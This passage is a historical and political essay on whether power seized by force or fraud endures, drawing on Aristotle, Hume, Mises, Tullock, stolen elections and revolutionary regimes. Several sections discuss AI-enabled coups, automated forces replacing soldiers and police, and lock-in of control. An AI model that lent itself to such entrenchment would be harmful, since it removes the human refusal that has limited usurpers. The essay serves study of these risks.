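# Does illegitimately gained power last, and would AI make it last longer?

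## What it means to take power illegitimately, and how its duration is measured

To take power illegitimately is to gain or keep it by coercion or fraud, against the rules or consent that are supposed to determine who holds it. Governments that began this way have lasted anywhere from months to centuries. In Modena, a small Italian duchy, a provisional government took office after an uprising on 22 March 1848 and was gone by 8 August. The Tokugawa shoguns, who secured their hold on Japan by defeating a rival house at Osaka in 1615, ruled until 1868. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) list both among more than 1,900 regimes in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*. Scholars disagree about whether force and fraud leave a weakness that later brings a government down, or whether a government that seized power is as safe as any other once it survives its first years. More recently,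 writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a ruler with very capable AI systems could do without many of the people whose refusal to cooperate has ended such governments in the past.

### The routes to power

People take power against the rules in five main ways. In a coup, people inside the state, most often army officers, seize the government, usually by using or threatening armed force. In an autocoup, a sitting leader unlawfully extends his own power or term, for instance by closing parliament or ignoring a term limit. In a stolen election, someone wins or keeps office through a false result. In a conquest, a ruler from abroad takes power. A revolution comes from below, and its most thorough form, the social revolution, is the violent overthrow of a regime with mass mobilisation and state collapse, followed by a rapid remaking of state and society.

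Conquests, revolutions and ordinary coups work mainly by coercion. A stolen election involves only fraud if officials just falsify the count, but it also involves coercion if police or gangs keep voters away. An autocoup usually involves both, since the leader claims legal authority he lacks and keeps soldiers ready to act against anyone who objects.

Real cases mix the routes, which affects when a regime is said to begin. King Victor Emmanuel III asked Mussolini to form a government on 29 October 1922. The appointment was legal, but it followed months of Fascist violence and an armed march on Rome. In November 1923 a new electoral law promised the largest party a majority of seats even if it won only a quarter of the vote. Djuve and colleagues count the year in between as a transitional regime and date the Fascist regime from the electoral law. Counting from the appointment would add about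 a year to the regime's duration.

Revolutionaries break the old rules on purpose and deny that those rules ever bound them. The definition still covers them, because they take power by force against the rules in place at the time, but their position afterwards differs from that of a junta. The political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, points out that officers who overthrow an elected government usually go on claiming to represent the people, and so accept popular sovereignty, a principle that counts against their own rule. A revolutionary party has its own principle, such as the leading role of the Communist Party or the oversight of society by Iran's clergy, and can teach it to the next generation in schools.

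How a ruler gained power is also separate from how he uses it. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) distinguishes usurpation from tyranny. Locke defines usurpation, "a kind of domestic conquest", as taking a place that belongs by right to someone else, and tyranny as using power beyond what anyone could have a right to, for the ruler's private advantage. A general who seizes the presidency and then governs within the constitution is a usurper but not a tyrant. A properly elected president is a tyrant if he jails his critics without trial, and if he then cancels the next election, he also begins to *keep* power illegitimately. Beetham thinks a bad origin usually does more damage than a breach in the exercise of power, because it taints everything the ruler does afterwards, though he allows that grave or repeated breaches can do as much.

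### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens with the questions of why people put up with the power of others and whether they should. It assigns the first mainly to social science and the second mainly to philosophy. People use the word "legitimacy" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

In the moral sense, a government is legitimate if it meets some standard that justifies its power. Philosophers disagree about the standard, including whether a government that seized power by force can meet it. John Locke held that rightful authority needs the consent of the governed, and complained that many people had mistaken force of arms for that consent. He compared conquest to demolishing a house, which may clear the ground for a new one but does not build it. Thomas Hobbes took nearly the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of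 Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a sovereign whom people promise to obey because he threatens them, such as a conqueror, is as legitimate as one they set up by agreement, so long as he protects them.

In the descriptive sense, legitimacy is the belief of subjects and officials that a ruler has the right to be obeyed. This usage comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who named three "inner justifications" for obedience in *Politics as a Vocation*: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader (charisma), and trust in legality. He also thought that an order people believe in is more stable than one they follow out of self-interest or habit. If he was right, belief should affect how long rulers last.

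The descriptive sense of legitimacy, whether people believe a ruler has the right to rule, is more useful for studying how long power lasts. A soldier who thinks his general has the right to command will tend to obey, whether or not that belief is justified. A regime that began with an illegitimate seizure can also become legitimate in this sense later, because "illegitimate seizure" refers to how someone got or kept power and "legitimacy" to what people now think of him.

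Beetham regards Weber's definition as a disaster for social science. If legitimacy is only a belief, he argues, then it starts to look like a product that rulers make through propaganda, and the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 becomes a failure of public relations. His alternative is that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs. He proposes three tests:

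- whether the ruler gained and uses power according to the established rules;
- whether beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules;
- whether the ruled, or the most important of them, have shown consent by some public act, such as voting or swearing an oath.

Power can pass one test of legitimacy and fail another, and it can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Beetham's example of a slow failure is Britain's electoral system, which in his view was losing legitimacy as its results matched the votes cast less closely. People's idea of fair representation had not changed, and the weakness existed before the public noticed it.

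The criticism is strong against anyone who measures legitimacy only with an opinion poll. Weber's question still matters, because officials and soldiers act on what they believe, but Beetham is right that the belief itself needs explaining. This has some relevance to AI. Better tools of persuasion would let a usurper produce legitimacy whenever he needed it if rulers can simply manufacture belief, but he has much more to overcome if belief depends on how his rule compares with values that people already hold.

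### Leader, regime and social order

We can measure how long at least three things last: the leader, the regime and the wider social order. A regime is the group that rules a country and the rules by which it governs, and it may outlive any one leader. China has replaced its presidents and prime ministers without a change of regime. A leader can also outlast a regime, as when a junta turns itself into a one-party state with the same man at the top. The social order includes, for instance, who owns the land, which religion or ideology prevails, and whether a country has kings.

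Iran shows how far measures of duration can diverge. Reza Shah took the throne in 1925 and lost it in 1941, and his son reigned until 1979, so the two leaders lasted about 16 and 37 years. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, whose dataset is widely used, count a single regime of 53 years. Djuve and colleagues split the same period into three regimes, the longest lasting about 25 years. They divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister with real power. Monarchy in Iran was far older than any of these regimes. Where the two datasets overlap, Geddes and her colleagues count 487 regimes, democratic and autocratic together, and Djuve and colleagues count 925. The average regime is therefore much shorter-lived in the second dataset, even before regimes are sorted by whether they took power through force or fraud.

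Some writers on AI consider a longer span than any of these, asking whether control could last for centuries or more. They call this lock-in, meaning that some important feature of the long-term future, such as who rules or by what values, has become very unlikely to change. Evidence that a dictator died in office does not show whether his regime survived him, and a regime that lasted seventy years is still far short of lock-in.

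### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime or leader still in power falls within the next year. A survival curve plots the share of a group still in power after each year. If the yearly hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The half-life is the time by which half of the group has fallen.

A hypothetical regime with a hazard of 5% a year has a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of surviving two years. Repeating the multiplication gives a half-life of about 14 years and a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. If the hazard were 1% a year, the half-life would be about 69 years and the chance of lasting 30 years would be 74%.

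| Yearly hazard (invented) | Half-life | Chance of lasting 30 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 14 years | 21% | 0.6% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | about 69 years | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | about 693 years | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The right-hand columns show why rule for centuries is a separate question. A regime with a 1% yearly risk of falling would look very solid to the people living under it, but it would have only a one in twenty chance of lasting 300 years. Anyone who predicts control for a thousand years has to explain what would push the yearly risk far below 1% and keep it there.

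Actual hazards vary with events. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down in any given year from 1880 to the First World War, against about 20% in the revolutionary year of 1848. Hazards can also change with a regime's age, but the average can fall even if no single regime becomes more secure. Suppose that half of all new regimes always face a 5% annual hazard and the other half always face 1%. In the first year the average hazard is 3%. After 30 years most of the fragile regimes have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 1.9%. A falling hazard is therefore weak evidence that usurpers become entrenched, unless the researcher has also allowed for differences between regimes that were there from the start.

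Regimes still in power are harder to measure because nobody knows how long they will last. Djuve and colleagues put them in a separate category, "still exists". In a hypothetical group of ten regimes, three fall within their first ten years, and two are only ten years old today and still in power. Of the other five, one falls before its twentieth year. Excluding the two young regimes means that four of eight survived to twenty, or 50%. Counting them as having fallen at age ten lowers the figure to 40%. The better method uses each regime for as long as it has been observed. Seven of ten survived the first decade, and four of the five observed through the second decade survived it, so the estimate is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Statisticians call the unfinished cases "censored", and leaving them out of an average tends to make power look more fragile than it is.

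Old regimes can bias the figures the other way. Djuve and colleagues begin their records in 1789 but include regimes that already existed then, such as Tokugawa Japan. Seventeenth-century regimes that collapsed before 1789 are missing, so long-lived regimes are overrepresented among the early entries. Researchers can correct for this by treating each older regime as under observation only from 1789, starting at the age it had already reached.

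An "ending" in these data is also broader than an overthrow. Djuve and colleagues record a new regime when a country with contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults, and when rulers guide a monarchy into a republic. Coups of all kinds are the most common ending, closely followed by changes that the rulers themselves directed. Measuring how often usurpers lose power therefore requires separating overthrows from these ruler-directed changes.

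### What AI-enabled control means

AI-enabled control is rule in which AI systems do a large part of the watching, deciding, persuading or fighting that people did before. States already use AI for some of the watching and deciding. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six systems, mostly through sources gathered in mid-2025. In Xinjiang, Chinese police pool biometric, medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs in one platform, which marks people for detention using fairly simple rules rather than machine learning. In Moscow, police used the metro's face-recognition system to find protesters and had detained 141 of them by 2022. Residents with a record of protest also reported arrests ahead of public holidays. In both places, people still made the arrests. The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. The other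 three systems are American, British and Dutch. Amsterdam dropped the Dutch one, a welfare-fraud detector, after audits found bias. The study covers features that help repression and leaves those that restrain it for later work, so its cases show what the tools do but cannot show whether any ruler stays in power longer because of them.

The larger claims concern more advanced systems. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would seize power using advanced AI in place of many human supporters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional coup, which needs many conspirators. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) discusses what comes after. Governments have so far had to avoid antagonising their own soldiers and police, who could overthrow them or stand aside while others did. Automated forces would weaken that check.

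There are four main views on whether illegitimate power lasts. Two are about history. One is that power taken by force or fraud does not last, and the other is that it can last as long as any other power. The other two views are about AI. One is that advanced systems would make seized control last, and the other is that control through AI would be unreliable and short-lived. Supporters of these views disagree on five points: whether the way a ruler gained power predicts how long he keeps it; whether a ruler with advanced AI would still need the obedience of ordinary workers and of enforcers (the soldiers, police and officials who carry out his orders); whether he would still be vulnerable to insiders, the few people close enough to remove him; whether his control would survive his death or a change of mind; and whether rivals abroad would bring him down.

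## The view that power taken by force or fraud does not last

In Book V of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle claimed that "no forms of government are so short-lived as oligarchy and tyranny". Later writers who agreed with him about tyranny gave other reasons. Some argued that every ruler depends on the cooperation of far more people than he could force, and others argued that a man who seizes power shows his rivals how to do the same.

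### Aristotle's tyrants

Aristotle defines a tyrant as a sole ruler who governs for his own benefit. Like Locke's definition, this concerns how a man uses power rather than how he got it. The two overlap in practice, because Aristotle says Greeks of his time immediately regarded anyone who took power by force or fraud as a tyrant.

Aristotle thinks tyrants fall mainly because people hate or despise them. Many of his examples are personal. Harmodius and Aristogeiton attacked the ruling family of Athens after it publicly dishonoured Harmodius's sister. Cyrus attacked King Astyages because he despised the king's soft way of life and thought his power was worn out. A tyrant is also less well protected than a king. He relies on mercenaries instead of citizen guards, and he distrusts his friends because they have the best chance of overthrowing him. Hostile foreign governments are another danger,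 and Aristotle credits Sparta with putting down most of the Greek tyrannies.

According to Aristotle, most men who won a tyranny kept it, but those who inherited one lost it almost at once, because they lived in luxury and people despised them. A modern history textbook from Macmillan similarly says that Greek tyrannies tended to be short because few tyrants managed to pass power to their heirs.

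Aristotle gives figures for the four tyrannies that lasted longest:

| City | Rulers, with years in power | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sicyon | Orthagoras and his family | 100 years |
| Corinth | Cypselus (30), Periander (40½), Psammetichus (3) | 73½ years |
| Athens | Peisistratus (17, with two periods in exile), his sons (18) | 35 years |
| Syracuse | Gelo (7), Hiero (10), Thrasybulus (less than 1) | about 18 years |

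The numbers are approximate. The translation on Classical Wisdom, for instance, gives Periander 44 years and the whole Corinthian tyranny 77½.

Aristotle attributes the two longest tyrannies to how the ruling families behaved. The rulers of Sicyon treated people with moderation and mostly kept to the laws. Cypselus was so popular in Corinth that he never had a bodyguard, and his son Periander, though harsher, was a great soldier. Aristotle also describes two ways of preserving a tyranny. A tyrant can kill outstanding citizens, ban clubs, employ spies and keep his subjects too poor and busy to conspire. Or he can behave like a king, by accounting for the taxes he collects and honouring people of merit. Aristotle expects the second method to make a tyrant's power last longer, so his view is less sweeping than his remark about short-lived governments suggests.

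The list is limited as evidence. It contains only the longest tyrannies, so nobody can work out an average from it, and Aristotle gives no matching figures for other kinds of government. He says only that kings lasted a long time in Sparta and among the Molossians, a people of north-western Greece, because their powers were limited. He also writes that a king's rule ends when his subjects no longer want him but a tyrant "lasts, whether they like him or not", which counts against his own case.

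### The argument from consent

Étienne de La Boétie, a French student who later became a judge, argued around 1550 that no tyrant could last without his subjects' help. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English edition 1942), he asks why a million people would obey one man with only two eyes and two hands. The tyrant gets his spies, soldiers, food and money from the people he oppresses, so they can bring him down without attacking him. If they stop supporting him, La Boétie writes, he will fall "like a great Colossus whose pedestal has been pulled away".

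La Boétie argues that a tyrant could fall without a fight, but much of his essay explains why this seldom happens and why tyranny might last for generations. The first generation obeys because it has to, but its children have never known anything else and obey willingly. Rulers also pacify people with entertainment. After the city of Sardis rebelled against Cyrus, he opened brothels, taverns and public games there instead of stationing an army, and never had to use force against its people again. The few who still want freedom do not know who else wants it. Above all, many people profit from tyranny. Five or six men influence the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred promote six thousand more, until almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer liberty.

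The Scottish philosopher David Hume applied the same reasoning to the tyrant's guards. He notes in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always outnumber their governors, so force is on their side and rulers have only opinion to support them. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume argues that fear alone cannot replace opinion, because one man's bodily strength does not reach far. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, so his power to frighten each person depends on what that person believes about everyone else.

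Hume uses "opinion" to include, besides approval, the beliefs that the existing government is about as useful as any other that people could easily set up and that the ruler has a right to power. He adds that "antiquity always begets the opinion of right". A usurper who survives long enough may therefore gain the support he lacked at the start, and on Hume's account he is most at risk of losing power early on.

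In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that "the strongest is never strong enough to be always the master" unless he turns strength into right and obedience into duty. Giving in to force is at most prudent, and a prudent person will stop obeying once it is safe to disobey. Rousseau also argues that a man who has enslaved half the world is still only one individual, and that when he dies his empire falls apart like a burnt oak.

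The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made the argument a prediction about all governments. He thought dictators had to follow public opinion as closely as elected politicians do, because revolution removes unpopular dictators just as elections remove unpopular presidents. He reasoned that people fight for the side they want to win, and that the larger side wins in the end. An armed minority may hold down an unarmed majority for a while, he writes in *Human Action* (Mises Institute edition), but eventually the oppressed will rebel. He thought better weapons could only delay this, because they could not be kept from the majority forever. Violence also wins friends for the ruler's opponents. A minority that wants to stay in power must persuade the majority that its rule is at least useful, and once it has done so, he argues in *Liberalism* (Mises Institute edition), it no longer needs force.

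Mises's example was the Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia as a small minority. Most of the population were peasants, who wanted their own land and rejected collective farming. Lenin accepted the division of the land and, according to Mises, kept power because of this concession.

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, assumed only that rulers need cooperation, which people can give without approving of the ruler. He explains in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Albert Einstein Institution) that a ruler must direct other people's behaviour, draw on money and labour, punish disobedience and run a bureaucracy, and that he depends on others for all of these abilities. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016), Sharp writes that if clerks, police and taxpayers withdraw their help, the ruler's power shrinks roughly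 in proportion. For this to work, Sharp says, they must keep withholding help while the ruler punishes them. The outcome therefore depends partly on the police and soldiers who do the punishing, and success rates for such campaigns vary accordingly.

Sharp's version is the easiest of these to defend, because a ruler cannot collect taxes or guard prisons by himself. This shows that he is vulnerable, but not when or whether people will take advantage of it. Mises makes a loose claim about timing, but he needs majority opinion to prevail, which is a much stronger claim. His student Murray Rothbard softened it in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* (Mises Institute), concluding that every lasting state must have at least the passive support of a majority, even if that support is mere resignation. But Rothbard infers the support from the state's survival, so no long-lived dictatorship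 could count against the theory.

### The argument from precedent

The way a usurper takes office also puts him in danger. Rousseau points out that if force gives a right to rule, then "every force that is greater than the first succeeds to its right". He was arguing that the supposed right of the strongest is nonsense, not predicting how long usurpers would last, but a prediction follows fairly easily. A colonel who captures the presidential palace has shown other colonels that it can be done and roughly how many soldiers it takes. He has also weakened his best defence against them, since he can hardly appeal to rules he has just broken.

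Syria had three coups in 1949. Husni al-Za'im overthrew the elected government in March. Sami al-Hinnawi overthrew him and had him shot in August, and Adib al-Shishakli removed Hinnawi in December.

A usurper also faces what political scientists call a commitment problem, because the people he displaces have little reason to trust his promises. Suppose he offers the former president and his generals a safe retirement if they give up quietly. Both sides might gain from the deal, but he has just shown that the courts and the constitution cannot restrain him, so the generals cannot rely on either to make him keep his word. They therefore have a reason to plot while they still can. He knows this, so he has a reason to arrest them first, and each arrest makes his promises to everyone else less believable.

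Aristotle and La Boétie both describe fear between tyrants and their subjects. In Aristotle's account, Periander cut off the tallest ears of corn in a field to advise a fellow tyrant to get rid of outstanding citizens. La Boétie claims that most dictators of the past were killed by their own favourites, because the favourites had seen how their master treated other people and could not rely on his goodwill.

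This argument applies much better to individual rulers than to the kind of rule they practise. La Boétie complains that the men who plotted against Roman emperors wanted "to drive away the tyrant, but to retain tyranny". Aristotle observes that one tyranny often gives way to another, and his example is Sicyon, which had the longest tyranny on his list. A country can have a coup every few years and remain under military rule throughout.

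A determined ruler can also stop a sequence of coups. Hafez al-Assad took power in Syria in 1970, after two decades of repeated coups. He died in office in 2000, and his son ruled until rebels drove him out in December 2024. Assad had learned from the same earlier coups as his rivals and knew which military units he had to control. A successful coup gives other officers a motive and an example, but they also need an opportunity. Estimating how much difference the precedent makes on average requires records of many coup leaders.

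### Why hatred of a ruler may not produce a revolt

Mises assumed that people who want a ruler gone will fight to remove him. The American economist Gordon Tullock thought this was a basic mistake, and Bryan Caplan uses Tullock's reasoning against Mises in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007).

Tullock imagines an ordinary citizen under an oppressive government deciding whether to join an uprising. The citizen believes the rebels would govern better, but if they win, he will enjoy the better government whether or not he fought. Joining might raise the chance of success from 0.53278 to 0.53279, a difference of one in 100,000, but it greatly raises his chance of getting hurt. Suppose, using an invented figure, that joining adds a 1% risk of death. The new government would then have to be worth a thousand times as much to him as his own life to justify joining for that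 reason alone. Everyone else faces the same choice, so a dictator could survive even if all his subjects wanted him gone.

This is a collective-action problem: people fail to get something they all want because each would bear the burden of acting himself while sharing the gain with everybody. Caplan adds that certain victory would not fully solve it, because somebody has to act first and a prudent dictator reserves the harshest punishment for whoever does. Even if people did not leave the fighting to others, they would have to weigh its dangers. If citizens expected a 10% chance of dying in a revolution, most would rebel only against a ruler whose policies seemed worse to them than that risk. An elected government has much less room to displease people, because voting against it involves almost no effort or risk.

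Caplan's historical example is strong evidence against Mises's prediction. In 1927 Mises published his account of Lenin's retreat on land. A year later Stalin began to collectivise Soviet farms, and by 1933 private agriculture had almost disappeared. Collectivisation caused mass starvation and millions of deaths, and it was still so unpopular in 1941 that many villagers hoped the invading Germans would abolish it. Mises could reply that public opinion prevails only in the long run, but he had treated Lenin's few years of unpopular policy as a test of his theory. If the long run can last for generations, his claim is of very little use for predicting how long a usurper will survive.

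Caplan concedes that dictators' policies often turn out to be popular. In Chile, for example, elected governments after Augusto Pinochet made little effort to bring back the socialism he had overthrown. But this is weak evidence that the public had constrained the dictator, because he may have shared his subjects' views, or they may have come to like what they were used to. Caplan cites research showing that East Germans remained more hostile to markets than West Germans after reunification, even after allowing for income. This is close to La Boétie's point about custom, and it helps a usurper keep power.

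Tullock went further and said he had never come across a clear case of a people overthrowing a tyrant. He thought most supposed examples were really fights between rival elites. He admitted that some people will risk their lives for others, especially for religious reasons, but considered them rare.

Tullock's calculation treats the danger to each rebel as independent of how many others take part, but police who can arrest fifty demonstrators in an afternoon cannot arrest half a million. Tullock also recognised, as Caplan mentions in a note, that if victorious rebels will punish those who stayed at home, the prudent course is to join whichever side looks likely to win. People's decisions then depend mostly on what they expect others to do, as in Hume's account of fear. A hated ruler could look secure for decades and then lose power within days because those expectations changed. Tullock's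 reply therefore refutes the idea that hatred alone brings a ruler down, but such a ruler is still vulnerable to any event that convinces large numbers of people to act at the same time.

### Stolen elections

The political scientist Joshua Tucker argued in his 2007 article *Enough!* that a stolen election can be such an event. Most people's complaints against a government come at different times, so a man who has been refused a permit, or whose brother has been beaten by the police, would have to protest more or less alone. Election fraud wrongs millions of voters on the same day. Each of them can expect others to protest, which makes protesting safer, and the possible reward is larger because overturning the result would replace the ruler immediately. The opposition also already has a candidate and a campaign organisation, so it can tell people where to gather.

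Serbia followed this pattern in 2000. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), stood for re-election on 24 September. Opposition observers collected results from polling stations and calculated that Vojislav Koštunica had won outright. The election commission gave Koštunica about 49% and Milošević about 39%, which would have required a runoff. Koštunica refused to take part. Coal miners went on strike, and on 5 October hundreds of thousands of people came to Belgrade and stormed the parliament and the state television building. Most of the police held back, and Milošević conceded the next day.

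When Slobodan Milošević fell in 2000, fraud was not his only problem. He had also lost several wars, and NATO had bombed Yugoslavia the year before. An earlier fraud had not brought him down. After his government annulled opposition victories in the 1996 local elections, people demonstrated for about three months, and he gave up the disputed city councils but kept the presidency.

In Ukraine in 2004, crowds occupied central Kyiv after officials declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner of a fraudulent presidential run-off. The Supreme Court annulled the result, and his opponent Viktor Yushchenko won the repeat vote in December. The protesters did not have to storm parliament because the court was willing to rule against the government and there was a legal way to replace the result.

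A disputed election gave Belarusians a shared grievance too. Official results of the 9 August 2020 vote gave Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, 80% and Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, whose rallies had drawn very large crowds, 10%. Enormous demonstrations followed, and workers at some state factories went on strike. But the security forces remained loyal and detained more than 30,000 people over the following months, and Russia promised to send police if Lukashenko needed them. Tsikhanouskaya had to leave the country within two days of the vote. In January 2025 Lukashenko claimed a seventh term with about 87% of the vote, and he was still president at the beginning of 2026, more than five years after the protests began.

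The Venezuelan opposition had unusually strong proof of fraud. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, its volunteers collected and published printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines. These showed Edmundo González beating Nicolás Maduro by roughly two to one. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52% and never released a breakdown by polling station. People protested across the country, including in poor districts that had once supported the government. The authorities arrested about 2,000 of them, and more than twenty people died. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

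Tucker's argument explains the size of the protests in all four countries well. It is less useful for predicting who wins, because a large crowd lowers the risk to each protester only if the police cannot or will not attack it. In Belarus and Venezuela the police attacked, and the demonstrations shrank. Four famous cases are also weak evidence of how often fraud brings a ruler down, since rigged elections that provoke no mass protest attract far less attention.

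Maduro did lose office, but only when American forces attacked Caracas on 3 January 2026, captured him and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president two days later. Maduro had stayed in power for about seventeen months after the election he falsely claimed to have won, and the government that had declared him the winner initially remained in place.

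## The view that seized power can last as long as any other

David Hume thought that rulers depend on opinion, but he did not expect usurpers to fall quickly. He claimed in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* that almost every government of his time or in recorded history had begun in usurpation, conquest or both. He was arguing against philosophers who held that people owe obedience only because they or their ancestors agreed to it. He replied that in most countries nobody had heard of such an agreement, and anyone who preached the idea would be imprisoned.

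### How time helps a usurper

In Hume's account, a bold usurper with an army or a faction can at first control a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters, because he gives his enemies no chance to meet or to count each other. Even the men who carry out his orders may want him gone, but none of them knows what the rest intend. People obey out of fear, and the new ruler has to watch for the smallest sign of revolt. Over the years, the country gets used to him, and people come to see his family as their natural rulers.

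The ruler's subjects accept his right to rule because he has held power for so long, and do not think it depends on their consent. The slow turnover of population also helps him. If one generation left all at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms, the newcomers might choose a government for themselves. But because people are born and die every hour, each newcomer finds the rules already working and follows his parents. Aristotle thought a tyrant's heirs usually lost power almost at once, whereas on this account a family becomes safer as it passes power down.

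Hume also gives examples in which time did not bring acceptance. The house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet support for the rival house of York seemed to grow daily. He also imagines a usurper whose troops prevent even a murmur of dissent for ten or twelve years, but whose subjects rejoice when their old prince returns with a foreign army. Acceptance therefore doesn't take a fixed number of years, and a country may be quiet without having accepted its ruler.

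### The Norman Conquest of England

William, Duke of Normandy, claimed that King Edward the Confessor had promised him the English throne. When Edward died in January 1066, the leading nobles made Harold Godwinson king instead. William landed on 28 September, defeated Harold at Hastings on 14 October, and took the crown at Westminster on Christmas Day.

The English did not accept William for some years. Exeter held out against him in 1068, and northern rebels took York with Danish help in 1069. His army spent the following winter burning crops and villages across Yorkshire, and many thousands of people starved. After he captured the last rebel stronghold, at Ely in 1071, no English rising came close to removing him.

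By then he was replacing the people who could have led one. Domesday Book, William's survey of 1086, lists who held each estate. The king had about a fifth of the land by value, the Church about a quarter and his lay followers about half. Historians estimate that English laymen had kept only around 5%. Just two of them, Thurkil of Arden and Colswein of Lincoln, still held great estates directly from the king.

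Castles allowed perhaps 8,000 settlers to control a population of between 1.5 and 2 million. Most early castles were earth mounds with timber towers, which a small garrison could defend. The Normans had built several hundred by 1100. At Lincoln they cleared 166 houses to make room for a castle.

William kept much else as it was, including the shires and their courts, the sheriffs, the land tax and the coinage, and he promised Londoners that they would keep the laws of Edward's time. His son Henry I made the same promise to the whole country in 1100, and that year he married Edith of Scotland, a descendant of the old English kings.

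A Norman law gives a rough idea of how long the English took to accept Norman rule. If a Norman died by violence and the local people could not produce the killer, the whole district had to pay a fine. This rule made sense only while the English were likely to murder Normans. Around 1179, more than a century after Hastings, the royal treasurer, Richard FitzNeal, wrote that the two peoples had intermarried so much that officials could hardly tell them apart among free men.

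William reigned for 21 years, and his male line ended with Henry in 1135. Two of William's grandchildren then fought a long civil war over the crown, but neither proposed to give the land back to the English. The new landowning class lasted far longer than any of its kings. Hume's account leaves out how much of this depended on dispossession. People did get used to the Normans, but William had first made sure that nobody else had enough land or armed men to offer an alternative.

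### How a revolution can produce a durable regime

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way find a similar removal of rivals in modern revolutions. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues found in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* that autocracies that began in social revolution are especially durable. Levitsky and Way (2022) try to explain why in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*. They count twenty such regimes since 1900.

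Most of these regimes start out weak. The old army and police have collapsed, and the rebels' own forces are often too small to control the country. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no presence outside Russia's main cities. Most new governments this weak look for allies and try to reassure investors. Revolutionaries with a strong ideology instead confiscate property, attack established religion or try to spread the revolution abroad, even though they have very little to defend themselves with.

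The people they threaten then fight back, often with foreign help. Civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions. A government that loses such a war is finished, but Levitsky and Way argue that one that wins comes out of it with three advantages:

- **A cohesive elite.** Leaders who believe that the enemy is at the gates treat defection as treason. They may fight each other for power but very rarely join the opposition.
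- **A loyal coercive force.** The revolutionaries build a new army themselves, so its commanders are also leaders of the party and see the regime as their own.
- **No rival organisations.** War gives the government both an excuse and the means to destroy other parties, landowners, churches and anyone else who could organise an opposition.

Each advantage protects the regime against a common cause of collapse: splits at the top, military coups and mass protest. The origin of the army is especially important. Kwame Nkrumah tried to place political officers in Ghana's existing army, and its commanders' resentment contributed to the coup that overthrew him in 1966. Revolutionaries who create a new army can put party men at every level from the start. Only two of the twenty regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell to their own soldiers.

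Surprisingly, this implies that moderation is dangerous for revolutionary governments in the long run. Bolivia's revolutionaries took power in 1952, nationalised the big tin mines and redistributed land. They then softened their programme and relied on American aid. They avoided a major war but never built a loyal army or broke the trade unions, and the army overthrew them after twelve years.

One objection is that some earlier condition, such as a strong tradition of central government, may make a country prone both to revolution and to durable dictatorship. Levitsky and Way reply that the usual causes of social revolution are defeat in war, a collapsing state and a ruler who has weakened his own institutions, all of which should make the next regime weaker. This answers the simplest version of the objection well, though they admit they cannot rule out every hidden cause. They also expect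 the regime's advantages to fade. Unity declines first, as the threat recedes and the founders die, and later commanders are less willing to fire on crowds. Surveillance and the weakness of independent organisations last longer. The theory therefore explains rule that lasts for several decades but gives no reason to expect it to last for several centuries.

### Cuba

*Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke, 2023) compares Cuba's two revolutions, which were less than thirty years apart, to show how much depends on whether revolutionaries have their own army. In July 1933 a bus drivers' strike grew into a general strike against President Gerardo Machado, who had stayed in office through a fake election. Police killed twenty demonstrators, junior officers led by Fulgencio Batista revolted, and Machado fled on 12 August. Students and officers then installed a radical government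 under Ramón Grau. The only real force in the country was the old army, which Batista now commanded. Antonio Guiteras, the most radical of Grau's allies, began to organise an armed group in November, but he was too late. Batista told Grau to resign in January 1934, after about a hundred days in office.

Fidel Castro's rebels defeated Batista in January 1959, after a two-year guerrilla war against an army of about 30,000. That army dissolved, and Castro's force of about 5,000 took its place. His government broke up large estates in 1959 and seized American-owned refineries, sugar mills and banks in 1960. It also tried to start revolutions elsewhere in Latin America, against the advice of its Soviet allies.

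Rebels soon took up arms against Castro in the Escambray mountains and fought until the mid-1960s. On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. Police meanwhile rounded up tens of thousands of suspected opponents, which broke most of the underground resistance in the cities.

Castro came out of these years with all three advantages that Levitsky and Way describe. His army grew to 300,000, and its commanders and the country's political leaders were largely the same men. The government closed independent newspapers and took control of the unions and the Catholic schools. Around 200,000 people emigrated between 1959 and 1962, including many of the business owners and professionals who might have led an opposition. The Communist Party took shape only in 1965 and did not hold a congress until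 1975, so party discipline cannot explain how the regime survived its first years.

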